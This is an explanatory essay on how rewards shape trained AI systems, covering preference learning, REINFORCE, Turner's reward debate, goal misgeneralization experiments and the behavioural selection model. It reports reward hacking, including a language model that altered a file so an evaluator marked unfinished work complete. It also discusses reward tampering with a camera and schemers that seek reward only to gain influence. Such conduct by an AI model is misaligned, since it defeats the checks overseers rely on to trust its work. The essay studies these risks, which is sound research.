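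In the vase example, the judges need not catch every replica. If they recognize a few and object, the engineers can infer that the judges want the original and penalize the swaps they missed. This method is much closer to the family's preference than a score for a text or a video, because it attributes the judge's approval to the events she had in mind. But it depends on a list of features that includes the heirloom, which brings back the pointers problem of matching her idea of the heirloom to something in the world.

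The engineers must also know what she believes. Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model to represent her beliefs, perhaps by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They haven't tested either idea. A model that only imitates her verdicts isn't enough, because the method requires knowing which facts she overlooked. The main theory also assumes that she reports exact values instead of making choices.

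### Preferences and the reasons for them

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences would be the wrong target even if choices were perfect evidence of them. The prevailing approach, which they call preferentist, treats people as roughly maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, takes maximizing expected utility as the standard of rationality, and tries to make AI systems satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

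Their most relevant complaint is that a preference is a thin concept, which ranks one option above another but does not include the reason. Values such as beauty, honesty and helpfulness are thick concepts, which describe a thing as well as evaluating it. People construct preferences from such values, often on the spot, so a system needs to know the values to predict what they would want in a new situation. Someone who keeps a vase because it is beautiful may want to replace it if the glaze fades, while someone who keeps it in memory of her great-grandmother will not.

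Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs these evaluations against one another where she can, and then decides. Some options may remain unranked, which a scalar utility can't represent. They want AI systems to follow norms suited to their social roles, such as the norms of a good assistant, and they want everyone affected to help negotiate those norms. Learning a reward may still suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values.

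Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating helpfulness as a simple feature, because judging whether an act is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do. This objection is strong against a reward that adds up a few measured quantities, but weaker against a reward model built from a large language model, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. Such a reward model might learn thick concepts. For example, it might infer that the family wants to honour the great-grandmother and use this to score an answer. Only its output and the choices it learned from would then be thin. That is still a serious defect, because the choices may not distinguish a reward model that infers the family's reasons from one that doesn't.

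*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that preference data will remain important because there is so much of it, and because the alternatives tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic. It also objects that the norms of a role can conflict, since a good assistant should be both honest and considerate, and there may be no correct rate at which to trade one for the other. Both points seem right. A role also doesn't remove the need to learn what people want, since a good assistant to this family would have to find out about its vase.

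But the reply accepts much of the criticism. Its example is someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a trip. He may have preferred Lisbon, he may have picked it arbitrarily, or he may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it. The record is "Lisbon" in every case, and preference training will treat it as evidence of a preference.

Researchers have mostly overlooked the question of what the preferences are for. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), the practice of substituting preferences for values goes back to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. The paper reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

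### More numbers or more about the vase?

An obvious improvement is to ask judges for several scores. A judge could give the blunt truth 2 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, which separates two motives that a single choice mixes together. Engineers could have done the same with the jailbreak data by training one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then deciding openly how to combine them. The labels are informative, but a 2 for accuracy is still a judgement about a text. A judge who wrongly believes that the vase is on the hall table will give full marks for accuracy to an assistant that tells her it is there.

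A rubric, which is a written list of things to look for, can be more specific. One line might award a point if the answer tells the family to lift the vase by its base and not by the handles. A reader can check whether its criteria are the right ones. The total doesn't show what earned the points, since an answer may get 3 points for good advice on lifting or for three other strengths. If the engineers train only on the total, the rubric makes the score more reliable and easier to audit, but the language model never receives the rubric's content.

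Checking outcomes makes the reward depend on what happened instead of on how an answer reads. Software tests can run a program, and the family can unpack the box and see whether the vase survived. The reward then depends on the object again, but only on the properties that are checked. Testing that a program works won't reveal a security hole unless someone also wrote a test for one, and finding an intact vase in the box doesn't show that it is the heirloom. The system may also interfere with the check. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment in which a language model altered a file so that an automated evaluator marked an unfinished checklist as complete.

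Other methods keep more of the pattern of choices. Suppose that a third of the judges rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry scores come out equal and predict an even split on every pair, so they lose this cycle. A model that stores a separate probability for each pair can keep it. Rafailov and colleagues mention a solution from earlier research called the von Neumann winner, which is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. It gives each answer a third of the time in the cycle, and always gives A with the 60 and 40 per cent groups. This treats disagreement better than a single score does, but the pairwise probabilities contain no more information about why anyone chose A, or about the vase.

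*AI Agents and Hard Choices* proposes using several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. If they all score the same option highest, the system takes it. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard and can ask a person. Adding a ten-euro note to the box of letters would then not settle whether to save the letters or the vase, because the note is too small to bring the models into agreement. The proposal is philosophical and nobody has tested it on a choice like this, but it would stop a system from attributing to the family a preference it doesn't have.

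Unlike any of these numbers, the advice "Use the padded box for great-grandmother's vase, but don't bother with the replica" is about a particular vase, distinguishes it from its copy and can be bad for reasons that anyone can state. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of such feedback they keep. At one end, the model learns from the original question, a written critique of its first answer and a revised answer. At the other end, preference training reduces the judgement to a single scalar.

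*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes one way to keep feedback in words. Its policy takes feedback as an input, much as an image generator takes a caption. It learns first from stored examples and then from feedback on new answers. The hope is that a model that already understands language can respond to new comments by combining ones it has seen, as image generators do with captions. Training still needs numbers to measure how well the model predicts each response given the comment, but nobody has to convert a comment about the vase into a grade.

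Verbal feedback has its own weaknesses. A judge who is wrong about the vase will write a mistaken critique, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models may learn to follow all critiques, including incorrect ones. Engineers may also discard the particulars before training. Bell and colleagues, for example, collect judges' written reasons and use a language model to turn them into principles for a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for training an AI system. People in their study preferred this constitution to one inferred from choices alone, and considered it more coherent and morally grounded. Models trained on the two constitutions had similar benchmark results, though the model trained on the constitution based on reasons put more emphasis on ethics and safety.

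However, their method turns reasons into principles by rewriting comments that are too specific, merging similar ones and summarizing what is left. This is sensible for rules that will apply to millions of conversations. But a comment about great-grandmother's vase would probably become a principle about respecting people's treasured possessions, and the assistant would have to learn from the family that the vase is one of them.

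## What does a reward do to the system that is trained on it?

A learning algorithm turns a reward into a change in the system, whether the reward comes from a camera, a simulator or a judge. In a neural network, the algorithm changes the weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to its inputs. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of algorithms called REINFORCE and showed that, on average, they change the weights in the direction that increases expected reward. Engineers have used a later refinement, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train both game-playing agents and language models.

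### One step of training

Suppose the heirloom, which is blue, stands on the left of the hall table, and a white vase stands on the right. The cat is coming, and the robot has time to guard only one of them. Guarding the heirloom earns a reward of 1 and guarding the white vase earns 0. If π(a) is the probability that the robot takes action a, and R(a) is the reward for it, the expected reward is

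J = Σ π(a) R(a)

The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

The gradient of log π(a) is ∇π(a)/π(a), so we can also write this as

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

The factor π(a) turns the sum into an average over the actions the robot actually takes, so the algorithm can estimate it from one action at a time. If the robot takes action A and receives reward R, the update, as *Gradient Bandits* (2019) writes it out, is

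θ ← θ + α R ∇log π(A)

Here θ stands for the weights, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) describe a very simple policy to which this rule applies. Each action has a single weight H(a), and

π(a) = e^H(a) / Σ e^H(b)

Both weights start at 0, so the robot guards each vase with a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose it guards the heirloom and receives the reward of 1. The gradient of log π(left) is 0.5 with respect to H(left) and −0.5 with respect to H(right). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of guarding the left-hand vase rises to 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or about 52.5 per cent. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 47.5 per cent.

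In a longer task, the algorithm can multiply the gradient for each action by the return that followed it. If the robot straightens a rug, shuts the door on the cat and then receives a reward, both actions become more likely. The effect on rug-straightening averages out only over many episodes, as the robot also straightens rugs on days when the vase breaks.

Two reward functions can express the same preference and still differ as training signals. For example, adding 5 to every reward in an endless task doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it does change the individual updates. Guarding the heirloom would now earn 6, and a single step would raise its probability to about 65 per cent. But guarding the white vase would earn 5, so a single step would also raise the probability of guarding the wrong vase, to about 62 per cent. The extra 5 cancels out on average but makes training much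 noisier, so engineers usually subtract a baseline such as the average reward so far.

### Blue, and on the left

The update rule contains only the number R and the gradient of the robot's own probabilities. The vase's condition helped determine R, but the vase itself is not in the rule. The gradient depends on what the network computed when it made its choice, which may or may not have had much to do with the vase.

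Suppose the network scores each vase by adding one weight if it is blue and another if it is on the left. Both weights start at 0. The heirloom has both features and the white vase has neither, so after the rewarded choice each weight rises to 0.05. The probability of guarding the heirloom is 52.5 per cent, as before. But the same step has strengthened the tendencies to guard blue things and to guard things on the left. If the family now swaps the two vases, the heirloom scores 0.05 for being blue and the white vase scores 0.05 for being on the left, so the robot is equally likely to guard either one.

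Real networks respond more strongly to some features than to others. If this one responds twice as strongly to colour as to position, the same reward adds 0.2 to the score of a blue vase and 0.05 to the score of a vase on the left. After the swap, the robot guards the heirloom with a probability of about 54 per cent. The reward was 1 in both cases, and the difference came from how strongly the network already responded to each feature.

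The engineers can also separate colour from position by swapping the vases at random during training. Guarding the blue vase then always brings a reward, while guarding the left-hand one does so half the time, so the weight for blue keeps rising and the weight for left does not. If the network could detect the heirloom's chipped foot, training could strengthen its response to that too. A reward can therefore help produce a system that guards one particular vase wherever it is moved in the house, provided the system can tell that vase from others and its reward in training depends on doing so.

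### Turner's argument

In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that rewards update a system and do not give it a goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward when it can have either the reward or the completed task, but not both. He argues that training will not generally produce such agents.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the network is processing trash and bins, so the updates strengthen whatever made it recognize trash and put it away. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, but Turner sees no reason why it should want that, since its training has strengthened tendencies to deal with trash rather than to seek updates.

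Turner accepts that if an agent puts trash away because it expects a reward, the update will strengthen that motive. But he asks why anyone should expect an untrained agent to think this way. If the training room is blue, the agent could equally put trash away because it expects the wall to be blue.

Turner argues, against a common objection, that selecting the policies that collect the most reward doesn't necessarily select policies that aim at reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Theorems proving that an algorithm will find the best policy don't settle the question, because they assume that the agent explores enough. Turner writes that if they applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine very rewarding would end up crossing the world to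 get it.

Turner also makes the stronger claim that a reward does not express how good an outcome is. He compares it to a schedule of reinforcement and cites reward shaping as the clearest evidence. This is too strong as a claim about reward functions. A bonus for moving towards the shelf doesn't mean that the family values the move, but the whole function still ranks policies, and potential-based bonuses don't change that ranking. His claim is much more plausible as a description of what a single reward does during training. Chris van Merwijk, replying to the essay, thinks the remaining disagreement over whether to call reward an "objective" is about terminology.

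Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restates the main argument by describing the steps of training. The model acts for several episodes, a separate program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model. The model never receives the score. Ringer contrasts this with giving a dog biscuits for sitting. He thinks training is more like asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only those that do, until eventually there is a dog that sits on command and has never had a biscuit.

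The breeding comparison shows that the model is never given a biscuit, but it leaves out that gradient training changes one network in small steps. Each step depends on what the network was already doing, as with the colour and position of the vase. A reply to *Models Don't "Get Reward"* warns against thinking of training only as selection, as if it picked a successful model from all the possible ones.

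### No access to the reward

An earlier essay, Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), describes this distinction as the difference between being optimized and optimizing. A bottle cap is highly optimized for keeping a bottle closed, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Evolution optimized people for replication, but people mostly pursue other things, such as having a family or leaving a legacy. A trained network is likewise optimized for reward, but that doesn't settle whether it pursues anything or, if it does, what. Mikulik uses "utility" loosely for whatever the system pursues.

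He imagines an agent that learns to reach the exits of mazes where the exit door is always red. In new mazes, the doors are blue and there are red objects lying around. The agent might still find the doors, it might break down and walk into walls, or it might skilfully find a red object in every maze. Researchers have since trained real agents that fail in a way much like the third. The engineers have stopped updating the agent by the time of the test, so the explanation for which of these happens must lie in its policy, not in any difference in reward during the test.

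Mikulik adds that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. But the man who moved abroad has no direct access to his forest, and he still wants it to survive. He only needs some way of representing it. A network could likewise represent reward without receiving it, for example if it had read a great deal about how engineers train networks. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed systems that start out as language models. In 2025 he acknowledged that such systems may well have thoughts about reward early in training, which the updates could then strengthen.

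### Systems that search for reward

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free system learns from experience which actions tend to be rewarded, without predicting their effects. A model-based system has a model of how the world responds to its actions, either learned or supplied by its engineers, and uses it to compare plans before acting. Suppose the engineers decide that the robot should guard the white vase instead. If they give a model-based robot the new reward function, it can work out a new plan immediately. A model-free robot will go on guarding the heirloom until enough new rewards have changed its behavior.

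A planner that calculates the expected reward of every plan and picks the plan with the highest does aim at reward. If the reward depends on the camera image, a planner with an accurate model would put a photograph in front of the lens at the first opportunity, even if nobody had rewarded it for doing so. A model-free robot that had never come across a photograph would not tend to do this. Turner agrees that systems which mainly search over an explicit reward, such as the theoretical agent AIXI, do optimize it.

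But a planner aims at the reward it predicts, and it may have had to learn to predict that reward. If the image and the condition of the vase always agreed during training, a predictor that tracks the image and one that tracks the vase would have been equally accurate. A planner using the one that tracks the vase would expect no reward from the photograph and would go on guarding the vase. So planning doesn't remove the ambiguity that the model-free robot faced with the blue vase on the left.

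Turner and the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagree about whether AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, aims at its reward. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate positions that it can't play out to the end. Turner argues that the network may have learned to favour something that usually goes with winning, such as capturing pieces, so the whole system doesn't necessarily aim at the reward. Gwern replies that a longer search reaches more finished games, where the reward is a win or a loss, and this corrects the network's mistakes. He points out that programs of this type give up territory or pieces when they are ahead to make the win safer. That is strong evidence that they don't just value captures. But when the program has little time to search, it depends more on the network's evaluations, and Turner's argument is stronger.

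Gwern's more far-reaching objection is that model-free training can produce a system that responds to reward as a planner would. He describes a network that chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the network has no inputs and learns to pull the left lever, it will keep pulling it after the engineers secretly swap the levers and stop the training. Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as an input, and trains through many such swaps. After a new swap, it will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switch to the other, even though its weights haven't changed.

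Probability theory shows why that could be the best policy. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the chance that a swap has just happened is 1 in 500. Each failure is four times as likely if there has been a swap. After four failures the odds of a swap are 256 to 499, so the network should keep pulling the same lever. After five they are 1,024 to 499, so it should change levers. REINFORCE trained the network to behave like someone doing this calculation.

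This refutes any general claim that model-free training can't produce a system that seeks reward. It also shows that Ringer's description is right about common training methods but doesn't apply when the engineers feed the rewards back into the network. It is less certain whether the network plans, because, as Gwern notes, a simple rule for changing levers after several failures could produce the same behavior. The levers also don't test for a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because there is no task apart from getting the reward.

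### How often the robot tries it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to *Reward is not the optimization target* that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by doing the task. He therefore expects training to move systems towards choosing actions for their expected reward. Lukas Finnveden added that the reward and the task nearly always differ slightly. When people judge the results, for instance, an AI system can almost always get slightly more reward by working out what will please them.

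The update rule indicates how fast this would happen. Let p be the probability that the robot puts up the photograph, and let each action have its own weight, as before. The photograph earns 0.09 more on average than guarding the vase, so the average change in its weight at each step is

α p(1 − p) × 0.09

If p is 0, the change is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, p takes about 740 average steps to rise from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. It takes about 56,000 to reach 50 per cent from 0.1 per cent, and more than 50 billion from one in a billion. Christiano is right about the direction of these updates, but a robot that almost never tries the photograph could finish training long before they had a visible effect.

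A robot that has learned in other tasks to look for whatever the judges or instruments respond to may try the photograph the first time it sees one. Turner raises this possibility too, because training strengthens a motive that earns reward in many different tasks more often than a habit of guarding vases, which earns reward only when there are vases. Steven Byrnes, another researcher who replied, describes an opposing effect, in which an agent that already wants to complete its task may avoid an experience that it understands would change what it wants. He would soften Turner's claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

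A policy can collect nearly all the available reward without reasoning about reward. A reply to Turner's later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* compares model-free agents to language models, which are trained to minimize cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. A language model doesn't have to reason about cross-entropy to finish a sentence, because it has learned rules of thumb that happen to keep the error low.

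### What an agent pursues and how it keeps score

*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) offers a way to accept most of Turner's argument and still count reward among an agent's goals. It distinguishes target states, the states of the world that an agent's actions aim at, from success metrics, the quantities the agent uses to represent how valuable those states are. Eating an ice cream may be a target state, and the value that a reward signal in the brain assigns to eating it may be a success metric. The vase robot's target state might be an intact heirloom, while the reward is the metric by which it learned to pursue that state. On this proposal, Mikulik's "utility" is a target state and his "reward" is a success metric.

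The main argument concerns agents that never stop learning. Suppose the robot has a patrol route that earns 0.9 a day, and discovers another that earns either 1 or 0.7, with equal probability. The new route is worse on average, at 0.85. But with a hundred days to go, the robot can try it once and keep whichever route is better, for an expected total of 94.9 instead of 90. On the last day it should stick to the old route. To make this trade-off, the robot needs a common scale for comparing the reward it gives up today with what it could gain from knowing more. According to the proposal, the agent therefore uses reward to choose between acting on what it knows and finding out more, so reward does more than push it towards new targets.

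This shows only that an agent which weighs up exploration in this way needs some measure of success, not that every agent which keeps learning has one. The robot with two weights explores because it picks its actions at random, and when its chance of choosing one vase is 52.5 per cent, it still tries the other nearly half the time. Its policy doesn't compare reward with information, since only the training algorithm uses the reward.

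The author, who posts as paul dfr, has since explained that a success metric is the number that measures success for the agent itself, not for the people who train it. Whether a reward is a success metric therefore depends on what counts as part of the agent. If the household robot carries its learning algorithm with it and updates itself every night, it seems reasonable to count the algorithm as part of the robot, and the reward as part of how the robot measures its own success. If the engineers trained the policy in a laboratory and then deleted the training program, the reward explains how the robot came to guard the vase, but the robot no longer uses it.

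### Could the robot's reward be wrong?

A representation can usually be mistaken, as when a map shows a bridge that isn't there. Suppose the cousin has swapped the vases and the camera program gives a reward of 1 for the replica. The engineers would call this an error because they meant the number to track the heirloom. Whether it is an error for the robot depends on how the robot uses the number.

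paul dfr distinguishes two ways of understanding a reward signal. On the constitutive interpretation, which he takes to be the usual one in textbooks, the reward is itself the thing of value. A robot built on this principle has simply earned 1, and there is nothing for the number to be wrong about. On the evidential interpretation, the reward is evidence of a value that the agent can't observe directly, much as a glimpse of an object is evidence of how far away it is. A robot built on this principle can treat a reward of 1 as misleading.

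Whether the robot treats rewards as perfectly accurate or as possibly mistaken would affect what it does. Suppose it has estimated the value of its situation at 0.5 and then receives a reward of 1. Its new estimate is 1 if it takes the reward to be perfectly accurate, and 0.75 if it considers the reward and its earlier estimate equally reliable. A robot that allows for errors in its rewards also has a reason to avoid drastic and irreversible steps, such as throwing away the "worthless" vase in the cupboard, because later evidence may show that the rewards were misleading.

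Standard algorithms don't treat rewards as evidence in this way. In REINFORCE, the reward only scales the update step and, if negative, reverses it. No part of the policy estimates what the reward might be evidence of. The network with the levers does use rewards as evidence, but only about which lever produces reward. Even if a reward were interpreted as evidence, it would represent only how good the situation is. To connect that value with great-grandmother's vase, the robot would need to represent the vase using some other source, such as its camera or its model of the house.

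## What do trained systems turn out to pursue?

A robot that guards the heirloom can earn the same rewards in training as one that guards whatever stands on the hall table, or one that does whatever it expects to earn the most reward. To find out which they have, the engineers need either a theory of which motives training favors or an experiment in which the motives lead to different behavior.

### Motives that survive training

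In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed such a theory, the behavioral selection model. In this model, a cognitive pattern is anything inside a system that influences its choices, such as a habit or a goal. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. The model predicts that the patterns most likely to shape the finished system are those whose effects on behavior during training do most to get them selected.

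Mallen and Shlegeris draw the possible consequences of these actions as a causal graph. For the vase robot, a simplified version is a chain:

robot guards vase → vase stays whole → high reward → pattern influences the robot in use → long-term effects

Patterns can aim at different links in this chain and still do equally well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, in which Mallen took the idea further, distinguishes three families:

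- A fitness-seeker aims at influencing the finished system, or at something just before that in the chain, such as reward.
- A schemer aims at a long-term effect and seeks reward only because it needs influence to bring that effect about.
- A kludge is a mixture of motives that aim at earlier links and happen to add up to a high reward. A fondness for blue things, a dislike of cats and a habit of staying near the hall table might be enough.

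The robot the engineers hoped for, whose only goal is to keep the vase whole, also pursues something that comes before the reward in the causal chain. It earns as much reward as the others while every reward is correct, but it falls behind if putting a photograph in front of the camera earns more.

These motives produce nearly the same behavior in training, so something else must determine which one a system acquires. Mallen's main consideration is simplicity. Training may favor a goal that applies to every task, as Turner also noted, and a fitness-seeker has one. A schemer also has a single goal, but it must take an extra step of reasoning about why reward is useful. If that step never changes what the schemer does in training, the step may gradually disappear. Mallen is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. He has also said that the model leaves out a system's reflection on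 its own motives, which might be the main influence on them.

One fitness-seeker might pursue a high reward for the whole episode, and another a high return on each action. If the only reward comes at the end, as is usual with language models, these two behave identically. They can behave differently if the engineers also score each action, because an action might then raise its own score while lowering the scores of later actions. An influence-seeker aims to be the system that people end up using, and it would give up reward to achieve this.

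### Changing what the robot can count on

An experiment that separates motives needs a definition of acting for the sake of something, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives one. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't start the fire if he could have the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

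In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, U the agent's utility and o the outcome. The main condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with o as it would have been under π]

Suppose the robot's utility is 1 if the vase survives, plus 0.2 if the hall is clean. If it guards the vase, the vase survives with probability 0.9, so the expected utility is 0.9. If it cleans instead, the vase survives with probability 0.5, so the expected utility is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Now suppose the vase is guaranteed to survive the cleaning whenever it would have survived under guard. Cleaning is then worth 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is more than 0.9, so the robot intended the vase to survive. Guarding also leaves wheel marks on the carpet. Guaranteeing that cleaning leaves the same marks would keep the value of cleaning at 0.7, so the robot didn't intend the marks.

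Some actions have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice, for example, gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that together meet the condition but would no longer meet it if any were removed. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which she receives as a side effect.

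This definition requires knowing the agent's utility, which researchers usually don't know. Ward and colleagues add a version based only on behavior, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when researchers fix that outcome in advance. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that maximizes its utility whichever outcomes are fixed and switches policy only when that increases its utility.

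The researchers tested the behavioral version of the definition on GPT-4, which they told to make a user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if he had mentioned an apple. The method can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Changing a prompt can affect much more than the outcome the researchers meant to hold fixed.

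The definition also counts means as well as ends. A robot that guards the vase only for the reward still intends the vase to survive, because that is how it gets paid. To tell it from a robot that cares about the vase, the engineers have to separate the two outcomes, as Turner did when he defined a reward optimizer by its choice between reward and a completed task. They could offer the robot each one without the other:

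| What drives the robot | Reward is certain, but the vase still needs guarding | Vase is certain to be safe, but only guarding earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the vase | Keeps guarding | Stops guarding |
| Desire for reward | Stops guarding | Keeps guarding |
| Habit | Keeps guarding | Keeps guarding |

Neither column is enough alone. A robot that keeps guarding when its reward is certain may care about the vase or may be unable to stop. The test also works only if the robot understands and believes the offer.

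### Coins and cheese

The best-known experiments on what trained agents pursue use simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. *CoinRun* (2023) notes that in such levels, a reward for getting the coin is equivalent to a reward for going right.

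Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what earned the reward. Every reward in training had been correct, so a faulty reward function can't explain the result.

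Ward and colleagues apply their definition to this agent. Putting the coin directly in front of it guarantees that it can get the coin immediately, but the agent still continues to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its policy.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent go for it much more often in tests, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. That agent had never seen a coin near the start, so training doesn't have to cover every position, as long as it makes going right a worse policy than going to the coin.

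It is harder to say whether the original agent was trying to go right or to reach the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so it seems to have learned to go right. But the training method, PPO, also uses a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The same rewards had therefore trained the policy and the critic to respond to different things, and neither had much to do with the coin.

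Other agents in the same study failed in ways unrelated to position. One learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the line was in the way. As with the blue vase on the left, the rewards in training had fitted both features, in this case colour and shape.

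Another agent received rewards for opening chests, and keys were valuable only because each chest needed one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pursue a stand-in for the goal when it is easier to learn or turns up more often than the goal itself.

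### Inside a maze-solving network

These experiments infer a goal from behavior. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside a network from the same line of research. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner region. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

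Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent came to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. It reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. The choice was not random, since a statistical model using only three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two goals, and that being close to the cheese activates one of them.

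About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 256 numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

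They could also redirect the agent by hand. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in a single channel, often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This didn't work for every destination, and moving the actual cheese was more effective than changing all 11 channels, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

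This is much better evidence than a high score that the network has a goal directed at an object. The network has an internal state that varies with the position of the cheese, it steers by that state, and it can be wrong about where the cheese is. But the goal is not directed at a particular piece of cheese. The channels show where cheese is, and training did not reward the network for telling one piece from another. The same is true of the coins. A household robot trained in this way might therefore learn to go to any vase, not just the heirloom.

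### When seeking reward pays

The agents in these games saw only images, so they had little chance of learning what a reward is. Language models may think about reward from early in training, as Turner acknowledged. A toy model shows when training would make such reasoning common.

The toy model treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not. Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt and s the average reward for one. The other attempts rely on skills specific to the task and earn an average of l. The expected reward is then

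J = ps + (1 − p)l

Suppose p is 0.001, s is 0.8 and l is 0.5. If a single weight controls p and another controls l, each through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, we can compare how much a small change in each weight would raise J:

- for the weight behind p: p(1 − p)(s − l), or about 0.0003
- for the weight behind l: (1 − p)l(1 − l), or about 0.25

So at first, the pressure to improve the specific skill is more than 800 times as strong. Once l reaches 0.8, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage unless it has improved too.

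Now suppose there are a thousand tasks, and that the tendency to seek reward carries over completely from one task to another while the specific skills don't carry over at all. Every task then strengthens reward-seeking, but each skill improves only through its own task. This makes the pressure towards reward-seeking a thousand times as strong as before, and slightly stronger than the pressure towards each skill. In simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more tasks it took for it to prevail.

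Variety helped the agent learn the intended goal in CoinRun, but it favours reward-seeking in the toy model. Moving the coin makes "go right" a poor policy, while "do whatever earns reward" is a good policy wherever the coin is. However, the toy model's result depends on specific skills not carrying over to other tasks, and careful arithmetic is useful in many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. The model also starts with reward-seeking attempts doing better than the others, and researchers would have to measure whether that is true of a real system.

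### Language models and their graders

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research looked for reward-seeking in language models by changing what the models believed about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it as a means to something else.

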